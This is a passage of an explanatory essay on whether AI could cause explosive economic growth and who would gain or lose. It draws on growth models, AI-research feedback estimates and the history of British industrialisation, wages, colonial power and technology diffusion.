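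In an economy like this workshop, automating 90% of tasks raises output per worker at most tenfold. Growth averages 26% a year, which is close to explosive, if the change takes ten years, but less than 5% if it takes fifty. If the nine displaced workers can't do the remaining task, output stays at one product a day.

Real economies are usually more flexible. A restaurant with plenty of good food and few waiters can serve a buffet. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when all tasks must be done in fixed proportions and rises as more of one task can make up for less of another. When it is below 1, every task remains essential. The table below uses Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for when displaced workers move to other tasks and Jones and Tonetti's for when nothing else changes. It assumes that tasks accounting for 90% of costs become free.

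| Elasticity of substitution | Output if workers move | Growth if this takes ten years | Growth if this takes fifty years | Output if workers don't move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 10 times as high | 26% a year | 4.7% a year | No change |
| 0.3 | 27 times as high | 39% a year | 6.8% a year | 2.7 times as high |
| 0.5 | 100 times as high | 58% a year | 9.6% a year | 10 times as high |

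Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for the elasticity between tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu consider 0.45 to 0.87 plausible, based on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, and say the figure would have to be below about one-third to prevent massive gains. Jones and Tonetti's figure is just below that threshold. But the table shows that the speed of automation and the mobility of workers matter at least as much as the choice between 0.3 and 0.5.

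Jones and Tonetti, who call bottlenecks "weak links", calculate that free and unlimited software would raise American GDP by only about 2% with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and by less with 0.3, because software accounts for only about 2% of GDP. They then suppose that AI does all the work people can do at a computer, which they put at a third of GDP, at no cost and in any quantity. GDP rises by less than a fifth with an elasticity of 0.3, rises by half with 0.5, and more than triples with 0.75. These calculations understate the eventual gain because they leave out whatever the displaced office workers might produce in other jobs.

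Jones and Tonetti also simulate a future in which automation and research speed each other up. If machines keep improving as they have in American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be at a constant growth rate. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% a year by 2030, and income becomes infinite around 2060, once the last weak links are gone.

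The slower simulation comes in three versions: machines eventually do every task, people always keep 3% of tasks, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the long run, growth explodes with full automation, but if people keep 3% of tasks it falls to the rate at which people become more productive, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. The three paths look the same for the next 75 years, so we could not tell in time from ordinary growth figures which one we were on.

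The simulations depend heavily on how fast tasks were automated in the past. Jones and Tonetti obtained those rates by asking ChatGPT, an approach they call a "heroic measurement". In their main estimate, machines in American business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. When they halve ChatGPT's automation rates, that minimum drops to 0.1 points, so the historical finding is fragile even if the logic of weak links is sound.

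Critics also object that the forecasts assume automation will come too slowly. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post, notes that growth in the fastest simulation is 13% in 2040, but predicts at least 30% by then because it expects automation sooner. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to economists' view that weak links are a serious constraint. However, *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a recent model in which growth can explode despite such bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti base their assumed pace of automation on the past, so their results can't refute the view that AI will depart from that pace.

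Daron Acemoglu's estimate is lower still. According to Jones and Tonetti, he expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, or under 1% in total. He gets this figure by counting the existing tasks that AI can profitably take over in that time and estimating the savings on each. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and got 0.7 points a year, or about 7% over the decade. Both figures are useful for judging AI's near-term effects on today's jobs, but we can't learn much from them about AI that could do nearly all work, because that is a different technology.

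Bottlenecks may also make AI more dangerous, because the large harms could come before the large benefits. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that breaking a single link can do great damage. An AI that is excellent at software and poor at everything else might add little to GDP, yet someone could use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

### AI that does AI research

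AI research could avoid the general economy's bottlenecks for a time, because much of it is done at a computer. Its scarce input is skilled researchers. If AI could replace them, each generation of AI would produce a better one, and progress might speed up without robots or new factories.

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than people could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would certainly follow. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show that even fully automated research could slow down, because each discovery can make the next one harder. They ask instead whether AI progress could keep speeding up with no increase in human researchers or computing power, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

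Their answer depends on how much of each improvement feeds into the next. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and follow the effect of one improvement through three steps:

1. Researchers find a way to train AI with 1% less computing. Used to train a better model, this saving raises the index by about 0.065 points.
2. The better model makes AI research more productive. Since coding agents appeared, each index point has raised research productivity by about 9%, so 0.065 points raise it by about 0.6%.
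3. Research that is 0.6% more productive eventually yields a further efficiency gain of about 0.6%, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.

The 1% gain thus leads to a 0.6% gain, then to one of about 0.3%, and the effect fades. If each index point raised research productivity by 15%, each gain would lead to another of about the same size, and above 15% each gain would be larger than the last. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, but they see ample evidence that the feedback is getting stronger.

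Their inputs are uncertain enough to reverse this conclusion. They assume that training efficiency triples each year, but the estimates they review range from 2.5-fold at the largest scale to tenfold. With the same growth in research effort, a 2.5-fold yearly gain would raise the threshold from 15% to 18%, while a tenfold gain would lower it to about 7%, which would mean AI progress is already self-sustaining. But if research effort has grown faster than they assume, each unit of effort has achieved less and the threshold should be higher.

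AI companies' own measurements show rapid change but are hard to convert into research productivity. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures from Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic showing that each engineer's daily output of finished code rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview gives a self-reported productivity gain of roughly fourfold. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Writing more code does not necessarily lead to more discoveries, and people often misjudge their own productivity. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, but the passage that Cunningham and colleagues quote does not give the initial share.

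Older estimates imply that one more index point is worth as much as 15% to 30% more AI researchers. If AI researchers accounted for half of all research spending, an extra point would raise total research effort by about 7.5% to 15%, so even the upper figure would only just reach the threshold. No company publishes AI researchers' actual share of spending. If it is still small, either the feedback is weak or AI is contributing much more than its cost suggests.

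Computing power may also limit research even if AI replaces the researchers. Ideas for training AI usually need to be tested in experiments, and by one estimate, OpenAI used 90% of its research computing for experiments in 2024 and 10% for final training runs. A thousand AI researchers sharing one data centre might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing, but their results were inconclusive.

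Progress could also speed up briefly and then stop, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose AI is good at making chips run existing programs efficiently but poor at designing new kinds of model. If the programs already use half of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double their speed. After that, progress depends on the research AI can't do.

Even a lasting acceleration in AI research might have little effect on the wider economy. AI could become superb at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as coding and much of mathematics, while improving slowly at nursing or management. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. In a recent model by Davidson, automated AI research leads to explosive growth under conditions that *A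 New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) calls "demanding". Revenue from better AI can get around some of the limits by paying for more chips and data, but this is slower because companies have to build and power the chips.

### Robots, energy and factories

Much of the economy is physical work, and Erdil and Besiroglu's figure of $15,000 for an AI worker does not include a robot body. They note that an industrial spot-welding robot costs around $100,000. If every AI worker needed one, each worker would cost $115,000, and by their formula the economy would have to save about 83% of its income to grow by 30% a year. If robots cost $20,000 each, it would have to save 36%. Many AI workers would not need a body, and robots would probably become cheaper as factories made more of them. Still, explosive growth appears to depend on cheap robots as well as capable software.

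The supply of chips may be less of a limit than it was. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million AI workers of human ability, fewer than the 165 million people in the American labour force. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, or tenfold in two years. Continued growth at that rate depends on money, electricity and chip factories.

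Factories and power stations have never multiplied that fast. China's economy grew by around 10% a year for a sustained period and peaked at about 15%. Erdil and Besiroglu think doubling that peak rate is feasible if AI helps with the building. But China was catching up with richer countries, which the world as a whole cannot do. A few slow steps, such as building a chip plant or connecting it to the grid, could also hold up the rest, just as unautomated tasks do.

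The ultimate limits are further away. The sunlight reaching the Earth carries roughly a thousand times as much energy as people use. Towns and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the planet's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so Erdil and Besiroglu reckon there is room to expand about a hundredfold. If land use grew in step with output, growth of 30% a year would use up that room in about eighteen years. Long before then, people would have to decide how much farmland and forest to give up, and land would once again become a main limit on growth.

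## Who gained and who lost from industrialisation, and whether AI would follow

Even an economy growing by 30% a year could leave many people poorer, because a growth rate doesn't show who receives the extra output. People often argue that AI will eventually benefit everyone because industrialisation did, despite hurting workers at first. Whether this argument holds depends partly on how bad the early decades of industrialisation were, but more on why workers' conditions later improved, since the same thing might not happen with AI.

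### Engels' pause

In 1845 Friedrich Engels, who later wrote the *Communist Manifesto* with Karl Marx, accused English industrialists of growing rich "on the misery of the mass of wage earners". In *Engels' pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) named a period of slow wage growth after him. Allen found that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (pay adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

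A Fortune (2026) article on the AI boom describes British pay as stagnant for more than 50 years. Allen's figures roughly support this, but they show the clearest stagnation between 1800 and 1830, when output per worker grew by about a fifth and real wages did not grow at all. Between 1760 and 1800 both grew slowly, with wages growing slightly faster than output per worker.

The figures also imply a large fall in the labour share. Suppose workers received £60 of every £100 they produced in 1780, which is close to Allen's estimate for the period. By 1840 the same number of workers would produce £146 and earn £67.20, or 46% of the total.

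Allen himself estimates a smaller fall in the labour share, to around one half. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) helps to explain the difference. Allen calculated the share with another price index, which gives a wage rise of 18%, and Crafts finds that Allen's method for output should have given a rise of 39% rather than 46%. With both changes, workers earn £70.80 out of £139, or 51%. Allen's growth rates for 1840 to 1900 then bring the share back to 60%, so on these figures workers eventually regained all of the share they had lost.

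### Why wages lagged

Allen's explanation is that Britain was short of capital. After 1800 the new inventions needed mills and machines, and the growing towns needed houses and streets. Machines and workers could not easily replace each other; Allen estimates the elasticity of substitution between them at about 0.2. The profit rate therefore rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% by the middle of the nineteenth. Workers saved almost nothing, so the money for investment had to come from owners, who saved nearly a fifth of their profits. By about 1850 they had built up enough capital for wages to rise in line with productivity.

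Allen tested this account with a model he fitted only to the income shares of 1770 and 1860. It reproduced the timing of the pause between those dates, which he had not built in. He concludes that the Napoleonic Wars and the tariffs that kept bread expensive were incidental, though other historians blame them for low real wages. His conclusion is too strong, because the wars and tariffs could have made the pause worse even if a model fits without them.

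Bouscasse and colleagues instead attribute the pause to population growth, which put more workers on the same land. Allen's model partly supports this. When he removes population growth, the pause disappears, because owners no longer have to equip so many new workers. But the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising. Allen's explanation is that capital had caught up by then, while Bouscasse and colleagues find that land had become much less important.

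Bouscasse and colleagues also date the stagnation in wages earlier than Allen does. In the wage series they use, pay stagnates in the eighteenth century and rises sharply after 1800, when Allen's real wage is flat. Their disagreement about the cause is therefore partly a disagreement about what happened to wages.

A simpler explanation is that there was little growth to share. By Crafts's figures, output per worker rose by only 16% between 1770 and 1820, and real earnings by 12%. Textiles, metals and machine-making, the industries people associate with the Industrial Revolution, still employed only 13% of workers in 1851. Annual population growth had also tripled to 1.1%. Crafts estimates that in earlier centuries that much population growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter, so he considers even a small rise a good outcome.

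These explanations have different implications for AI. If the pause came from slow productivity growth, it is a poor precedent for a technology that raises productivity quickly. If it came from population growth, it could recur even in rich countries with few births, because an AI system that can do a person's job competes with workers much as an additional worker would, and its earnings go to its owner.

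Allen's explanation seems the most relevant to AI, which also needs enormous investment in chips, buildings and power stations. But in his account, the pause in wage growth ended because production needed both capital and labour, so every new mill raised the demand for workers. If AI can replace workers, building more of it may not raise that demand.

### Did the labour share fall?

Crafts doubts that workers' share of income fell at all, because the prices workers paid moved differently from the prices of what they made. For example, a mill's workers might earn £60 for making 100 pieces of cloth, which sell for £100. Better machines then let them make 150 pieces, but competition cuts the price by a third, so the cloth still sells for £100. Output per worker has risen by half. If the workers still earn £60 and bread costs the same as before, their real wage has not risen, but they still receive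 60% of the revenue. The gain has gone to the people who buy cloth, many of them abroad.

To measure the labour share, one should therefore compare wages with the prices of British output, not with the cost of living. Allen lacked the price data for this in 2009. Crafts made the comparison with newer estimates and found that wages measured this way rose by 44% between 1780 and 1840, slightly more than output per worker. The table gives labour's percentage of national income as estimated by Crafts, by Allen in 2009, and by Gregory Clark, who has long argued that workers did well out of industrialisation.

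| Year | Allen | Clark | Crafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | 55 | 60 | 57 |
| 1800 | 56 | 58 | 56 |
| 1820 | 48 | 61 | 59 |
| 1840 | 49 | 65 | 59 |
| 1860 | 44 | 65 | 60 |

Clark's wage series is the most optimistic, with real earnings up by 46.5% between 1780 and 1840. Allen objects that Clark made some parts of the price index worse, and says that even Clark's wages show a pause, though a milder one. Crafts finds no fall in the labour share even though he uses the earnings data behind the pessimistic case rather than Clark's wages, which makes his result more persuasive. Allen reached a similar result in 2019, when he used tables of incomes by social class to estimate a labour share of 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846.

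By Crafts's estimates, profits rose from 17% of national income in 1770 to 31% in 1860. The share going to landowners fell from 22% to 8.5% over the same period, so most of the share that the new rich gained came from the old rich.

ITIF's *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* goes further and treats the whole idea of a pause as a misreading that opponents of technology use against AI. It is right that the evidence for a transfer from workers to capitalists is weak, and that bad harvests and war debts held incomes down. But the slow productivity growth it cites does not make workers' experience any better. In Crafts's table, real earnings were only 14% higher in 1830 than in 1770. ITIF also suggests distrusting the term "Engels' pause" because Engels used it, although Allen coined it.

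One of its main pieces of evidence is a 1983 article by Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson, which found large material gains after 1820, even after allowing for health and the environment. Fifteen years later, Charles Feinstein produced the lower wage estimates that Allen and Crafts both draw on.

The evidence on health is less encouraging than the evidence on the labour share. Life expectancy at birth in England reached about 40 years in the 1820s and then barely changed until around 1870, although wages were rising by the end of that period. Life expectancy was much lower in the big industrial towns. In *Height, Health and History* (1990), Roderick Floud, Kenneth Wachter and Annabel Gregory found that military recruits born around the middle of the century were shorter than those born a generation earlier. Height reflects nutrition and disease in childhood, so this suggests that childhood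 conditions had worsened. Critics reply that the army took volunteers, and may have attracted poorer and therefore shorter men as civilian pay improved. The life expectancy figures don't have that problem, and they are hard to reconcile with a broad improvement in urban life before 1850.

### The hand-loom weavers

Averages also hide what happened to particular trades. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of work before mechanisation and 300 by about 1795, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024). Spinners rioted against the machines in 1779 but then stopped, because other work was easy to find. All the new yarn needed weaving, and people still wove by hand at home.

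The number of hand-loom weavers rose from about 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. In 1768 a weaver near Manchester earned about 70% of a building labourer's wage, but for most of the twenty years from the late 1790s, weavers earned far more than labourers. Their nominal weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805.

Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, argues that this prosperity led to its own end. As a hypothetical example, if an early power loom could do a weaver's work for 150 pence a week, nobody would install it while weavers earned 75 pence, but it would save a lot of money if they earned 276 pence. High wages therefore made even crude power looms worth developing, and engineers later improved them. Power looms wove about 5% of Britain's cotton cloth around 1815 and 95% around 1845. Hand-loom weavers' pay was back to 75 pence a week by 1830, and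 by 1850 only 43,000 of these weavers were left.

The power loom was probably not the only cause of the fall in weavers' wages. Acemoglu and Johnson report that weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820, when hand looms still made most of the cloth. Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to start, so the boom had drawn in many new workers who competed for the same orders. The power loom then made it impossible for wages to recover.

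In this history, automating one stage of production made workers at the next stage busier and better paid for a generation, and employment peaked just before the trade collapsed. Programmers could follow a similar path if AI first makes software cheaper to write, raising demand for people who can check and combine it, and later does the checking and combining too. Programmers are also highly paid, which gives AI companies a strong reason to automate their work.

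### Ricardo changes his mind

The economist David Ricardo formed his views on machinery during the weavers' good years. In 1817 John Barton, another writer on economics, wrote to him that machines could reduce the demand for labour, and Ricardo rejected the argument. In 1819 he told Parliament that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter called "On Machinery" to the third edition of his *Principles*, in which he said his opinion had undergone "a considerable change".

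His example in that chapter is a capitalist with £20,000, of which £13,000 pays for labour each year. The capitalist sets half the men to build a machine and the other half to produce food and other necessaries. At the end of the year he has a machine worth £7,500 and, after taking his usual £2,000 profit, only £5,500 left to employ people. His income is as high as before, but he can employ fewer than half as many workers. Ricardo used the example to show that an investment can pay its owner well while reducing what is available for wages.

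Acemoglu and Johnson think that events changed Ricardo's mind more than Barton did. He entered Parliament in 1819 and sat on a committee on poor relief while weavers were protesting about their pay. The timing makes the connection plausible, though no document proves it. The change also had limits, according to a reading that Acemoglu and Johnson attribute to Joel Mokyr and two co-authors, in which Ricardo still expected higher productivity to increase saving and eventually the demand for labour.

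In a letter of June 1821, which Acemoglu and Johnson quote, David Ricardo wrote that if machines could do every job that people did, nobody would want to hire workers. Nobody could build such machines in 1821, so the remark had little bearing on weavers, but many forecasters now expect AI with that ability.

### Displacement and reinstatement

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo address this debate with a model in which production consists of many tasks, each done by people or machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which they call the displacement effect. New technology can also create tasks that people do better than machines, such as repairing engines or operating telephone exchanges. They call this the reinstatement effect, because it brings labour back into production.

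In an economy that spends equally on 100 tasks, of which people do 60, workers would receive 60% of income. If machines took over ten of those 60 tasks, their share would fall to 50%. Average pay could still rise, but only if automation raised output per worker by more than a fifth, because workers would get five-sixths of their former share. Ten new human tasks would bring the share back only to about 55%, as people would then do 60 tasks out of 110, and restoring it to 60% would take 25 new tasks.

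In industrial Britain, machines displaced workers before they created many new tasks. Acemoglu and Johnson find that new tasks were not central before the railway age began in the 1830s, or widespread until after about 1850. They argue that workers also needed enough bargaining power to claim a share of the gains. Kishtainy also places the stronger growth of new tasks in the second half of the nineteenth century. Crafts's figures suggest an earlier start. The lower middle class, which included many of the new occupations, grew from 253,000 families in 1798 to 649,000 in 1846, or from 8.6% of families to 15.4%. This growth helps explain how the labour share could hold steady while weavers went hungry, though few ruined weavers can have moved into these occupations.

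As Allen describes it, the model tends to correct too much automation. When machines replace workers, wages fall, which makes it more profitable to invent tasks that use people and less profitable to invent machines that replace them. As inventors turn to creating tasks for people, employment recovers.

AI could break this mechanism, which works only if people have an advantage in the new tasks. Earlier machines each did a narrow range of work. A power loom could not repair itself or keep the mill's accounts, so a growing cotton industry needed mechanics and clerks. If a general AI system can learn a new task as soon as someone invents it, employers may give the task straight to AI. They might keep people in some jobs if wages fell, but inventors would not design new work around people unless people were still better or cheaper at it.

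The usual reply is Ricardo's own theory of comparative advantage. Even if AI is better at everything, it is more profitable to use AI where its lead is greatest and leave other work to people, as long as there isn't enough AI to do it all. That is a good reason to expect jobs to survive while computing power is scarce, but it doesn't guarantee that they will pay well. If AI can do an hour of someone's work for $2, no employer will pay a person much more than $2 for the same result. Wages could stay high where customers or the law require a human, but the cost of AI would hold them down elsewhere.

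### The comparison with horses

Some economists cite horses as a reason to doubt that workers will always find new tasks. Railways took over long-distance transport in the nineteenth century, but horses still ploughed fields and hauled goods over short distances. According to Clark's *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901. Engines then became good enough to do the remaining jobs, and by 1924 there were fewer than 2 million. Clark notes that some wage would always have kept the horses in work, but it was too low to pay for their feed.

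The comparison shows that machines can help workers for a century and still harm them later. It also shows that even if there is always work, it may not always pay a living wage. Norbert Wiener made the same point about labourers and steam shovels.

People did better than horses in the twentieth century because they could learn new jobs, and this is the usual objection to comparing the two. The objection is weaker if AI learns the new jobs too. Some work may last longer because people prefer humans to do it. Parents may want a human teacher even if a machine teaches as well, and few people would watch robots play football instead of their own team.

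The comparison with horses fails more clearly for survival than for wages. Horses owned nothing, so they had no other income when their labour lost its value, and their owners stopped breeding them. People own houses, pensions and shares, and many can vote for taxes and public benefits. A person whose labour is worth nothing can still live well on other income. But most people own too little to live on without working, so if their labour lost its value, they would depend on what others chose to share.

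### Young workers in 2026

So far there is no sign of general displacement, according to *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, an August 2026 study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. But the study finds that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers. One might expect displacement to appear first among these workers, because junior staff often do the routine writing, coding and research that AI does best.

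The gap compares groups, so it could widen because exposed jobs shrink or because other jobs grow faster, and it does not measure how many jobs AI has destroyed. Many exposed jobs are in technology companies, which hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose. It is difficult to separate that cycle from AI's effect, but a gap that persists as the cycle fades would be harder to explain without AI.

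The economist Alex Tabarrok told Fortune in April 2026 that it was much too early to call this an Engels' pause, and that AI had so far only increased the number of jobs. The survey of executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite fits his view better than the view that one has begun, as nine in ten respondents reported no effect on employment. The labour share has not fallen much either. But total employment can rise while one group loses, and the number of weavers rose for forty years before it collapsed. The job figures for 2026 are much weaker evidence about AI that could do most work than about AI as firms now use it.

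Tabarrok also argues that 40% unemployment and a three-day working week are the same thing. Both cut total working hours by the same amount, because if there is only 60% as much work to do, two in five workers could lose their jobs, or everyone could work three days instead of five. He recommends declaring an "AI dividend" and creating more holidays. But the two outcomes would feel very different, and markets would not necessarily produce the shorter week. Workers would gain from it only if three days' pay, plus any dividend, covered the living costs that five days' pay covers now.

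### Costs outside the wage record

British wage series leave out most of the people whom the cotton industry affected. On the eve of the American Civil War, enslaved people in the southern United States grew most of Britain's raw cotton. Slavery was older than the cotton mills, but the mills' demand made it more profitable and helped spread it westward. The American census counted about 700,000 enslaved people in 1790 and nearly 4 million in 1860. They earned no wages, so their condition does not lower any average that Allen or Clark calculated. The phrase "it hurt at first" does not describe what happened to those who died enslaved, because no later gain reached them. The wage series also omit India's hand spinners, who were once the most productive in the world and whose country was being conquered by colonisers as Lancashire's mills expanded.

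Animals appear in economic statistics only as products. Industrialisation eventually made it possible to raise chickens and pigs indoors in enormous numbers, by providing manufactured feed, drugs and refrigerated transport. People now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, about ten per person, and most are chickens. Anyone who gives animal suffering substantial moral weight could conclude that industrialisation has done more harm than good overall, even though human life has improved greatly.

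Burning coal, and later oil and gas, also harmed people who had no say in it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that the world was about 1.1°C warmer in 2011–2020 than in 1850–1900, and found that the communities which had contributed least to the warming often suffered the most from it. Many of these communities have also gained from industrial medicine and technology, so climate damage does not by itself show that they are worse off overall. But some of the harm came after the benefits, not before them as "it hurt at first" implies.

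### What "it turned out well" can mean

Later generations of British workers were much richer. By Allen's figures, the real wage in 1900 was about two and a half times that of 1780, and it has risen greatly since.

Industrialisation largely benefited later generations rather than the people it harmed. By Crafts's figures, average real earnings rose by only 6% between 1780 and 1820, the whole working life of someone who was 20 in 1780. Someone who was 20 in 1820 did better, as earnings had risen by 39% by 1860. A weaver who entered the trade at its peak in 1805 would have lost most of his income before middle age.

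Economists sometimes use a weaker standard, under which a change is good if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if they never pay them. AI could easily meet this standard while leaving most people poorer. Suppose an economy produces £100 and workers receive £60. AI triples output to £300 but cuts the labour share to 10%, so wages halve to £30. Transferring £30, a tenth of the new output, from owners to workers would restore the workers' income and still leave the owners with £240, up from £40 before AI.

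British workers gained from industrialisation mostly through higher wages rather than transfers, because employers came to need more workers. If AI removes that need, most people could share in the gains only by owning part of the new wealth or receiving some of it from its owners.

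## Power between countries and between rulers and citizens

Whether the owners of AI share its gains will depend partly on whether anyone has the power to make them. Industrialisation redistributed that kind of power. The countries that industrialised early came to dominate most others, while ordinary people in the dominant countries slowly won votes, schools and pensions. Some writers fear that AI will again let a few countries dominate the rest, and that this time ordinary people will lose influence at home.

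### The Great Divergence

Britain and China had similar output per head before 1750, according to estimates that Aoki (2022) reproduces in *A Pomeranzian Growth Theory of the Great Divergence*. Western Europe then pulled far ahead, a change that historians call the Great Divergence. Angus Maddison's estimates of output per head, in 1990 dollars, show how wide the gap became:

| Year | Britain | China | Britain's lead |
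|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 1,706 | 600 | 2.8 times |
| 1870 | 3,190 | 530 | 6.0 times |
| 1913 | 4,921 | 552 | 8.9 times |

Maddison already has Britain well ahead in 1820, and historians still dispute when the gap opened.

The historian Kenneth Pomeranz argues that science, markets and institutions can't explain why Britain pulled ahead of China, because China was not far behind in any of them. In his account, the Yangzi Delta, China's richest region, was about as rich as the Netherlands in the eighteenth century, and both Europe and China were short of farmland and forest. Britain escaped these shortages because it could burn coal instead of wood and import cotton, sugar and timber from the Americas.

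Aoki built a model to show how such a one-off gain in land could start lasting growth. At first everyone farms, and families make their own cloth and tools in their spare time. This part-time work never becomes more productive, because farmers rarely exchange what they learn. Extra land lets fewer farmers feed everyone, and the rest move into full-time manufacturing, where they improve with practice. They make better equipment for farmers, which frees more workers for manufacturing. Growth continues as long as the population doesn't rise too fast. Aoki assumes that only full-time manufacturing improves, so the model shows that Pomeranz's explanation is coherent but can't confirm it.

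China's figures matter most for the comparison with AI. Its output per head was slightly lower in 1913 than in 1820, so Britain's lead kept widening. A rival that follows the leader's path a few years late is in a much better position than China was.

### The First Opium War and colonial conquest

Industrial countries also gained a military advantage. In 1839 the Chinese official Lin Zexu destroyed more than 20,000 chests of opium, most of which British merchants had smuggled in from India. Britain sent a fleet, later joined by the *Nemesis*, an iron steamer of the East India Company that needed only about six feet of water and could move against wind and current. The *Nemesis* attacked forts and war junks in the rivers near Canton and towed sailing ships to places they could not have reached alone. In 1842 the British went up the Yangzi and took Zhenjiang, where they could block the canal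 that carried grain to Beijing. China gave up Hong Kong, opened five ports to British trade and agreed to pay 21 million silver dollars.

Most British warships still used sails, but a few steamers gave Britain an advantage in war well before steam had its full effect on the economy.

Europeans and their descendants controlled about 35% of the world's land in 1800 and about 84% in 1914. In some of these conquests, modern weapons kept the invaders' losses very low. At Omdurman in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army with machine guns killed more than 10,000 Sudanese soldiers and lost about 50 of its own. The harms to conquered people included stolen land, forced labour and, in the Congo under Leopold II of Belgium, probably millions of deaths.

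But better technology did not always decide the outcome. Britain won control of Bengal in the mid-eighteenth century with the help of Indian soldiers and bankers, before it had steamships or machine guns. Afghan fighters destroyed a British army retreating from Kabul in 1842, the same year China surrendered to Britain. Ethiopia defeated Italy at Adwa in 1896 with modern rifles, many of them bought from Europeans. Japan, which American warships had forced to open its ports in 1854, industrialised fast enough to defeat Russia in 1905. Countries could keep their independence if they bought modern weapons or industrialised in time.

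### What a ten-year lead is worth

AI might leave followers less time. Suppose two economies are the same size, and one of them begins to grow some years before the other. Once both are growing at the same rate, the leader stays ahead by a constant multiple, which is (1 + growth rate) raised to the power of the delay in years:

| Delay | Leader's size at 2% growth | Leader's size at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
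| 1 year | 1.02 times the follower's | 1.3 times |
| 5 years | 1.10 times | 3.7 times |
| 10 years | 1.22 times | 13.8 times |

At 2% annual growth, a ten-year lead leaves one country's economy 22% larger than the other's. At 30%, the same lead produces a wider gap than Maddison finds between British and Chinese incomes in 1913. If the follower grows by 2% a year during those ten years, the leader's economy is still about eleven times as large at the end.

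Followers can often grow faster than leaders because they can copy them. If the leader grows 30% a year and the follower 40%, the follower catches up from one year behind in about three and a half years, but from ten years behind in about 35. The danger of lasting dominance therefore depends heavily on how far behind the followers start.

The United States and China are fairly close in AI. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its index. According to SiliconANGLE, the Chinese company Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its best model, which anyone can download and run. The index doesn't convert into years, and leading companies may have stronger unreleased models, but these scores don't suggest a ten-year lead.

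A short delay can still matter if AI improves quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, the AI of a follower one year behind could complete tasks only an eighth as long as the leader's. If the tasks that only the leader's AI could complete included breaking into a rival's computer networks, a one-year lead might be enough to do serious damage.

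To make a lead permanent, a country would also have to stop others from catching up, for example by conquering them or cutting off their supply of chips. Britain's bans on exporting machinery failed to stop its competitors, and the United States' economy outgrew Britain's before the end of the nineteenth century.

### Ding's case for diffusion

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that inventing a technology first decides which country leads. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that countries rise when they spread a general-purpose technology through their whole economy faster than their rivals do. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, review his evidence, which covers three periods:

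- In the first Industrial Revolution, Britain had many engineers who could install machines across a wide range of industries. Some of them trained at mechanics' institutes, which held lectures in the evening.
- In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts more widely and pulled ahead in productivity.
- In the 1980s, Japan dominated consumer electronics, but American companies put computers to use in more of the economy, which helped to produce the boom of the 1990s.

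Ding attributes these differences mainly to education and training that give many people the relevant engineering skills. He thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread AI, although China produces many patents and scientific papers.

Daniel Drezner, one of the reviewers, points out that Ding identifies general-purpose technologies in hindsight, and that politicians rarely plan for benefits that take decades to arrive. Another reviewer, David Kang, argues that Japan was too small to overtake the United States, whereas China, with four times the American population, could match American output with a quarter of the output per head. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, because a large population also costs a state a great deal to support, and that China's output is about 65% of America's, below Japan's peak of 71%. His reply shows that Japan was a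 serious competitor, but it doesn't rule out Kang's simpler explanation of why Japan fell short. The Japanese case is therefore weaker evidence for the importance of diffusion than Ding suggests.

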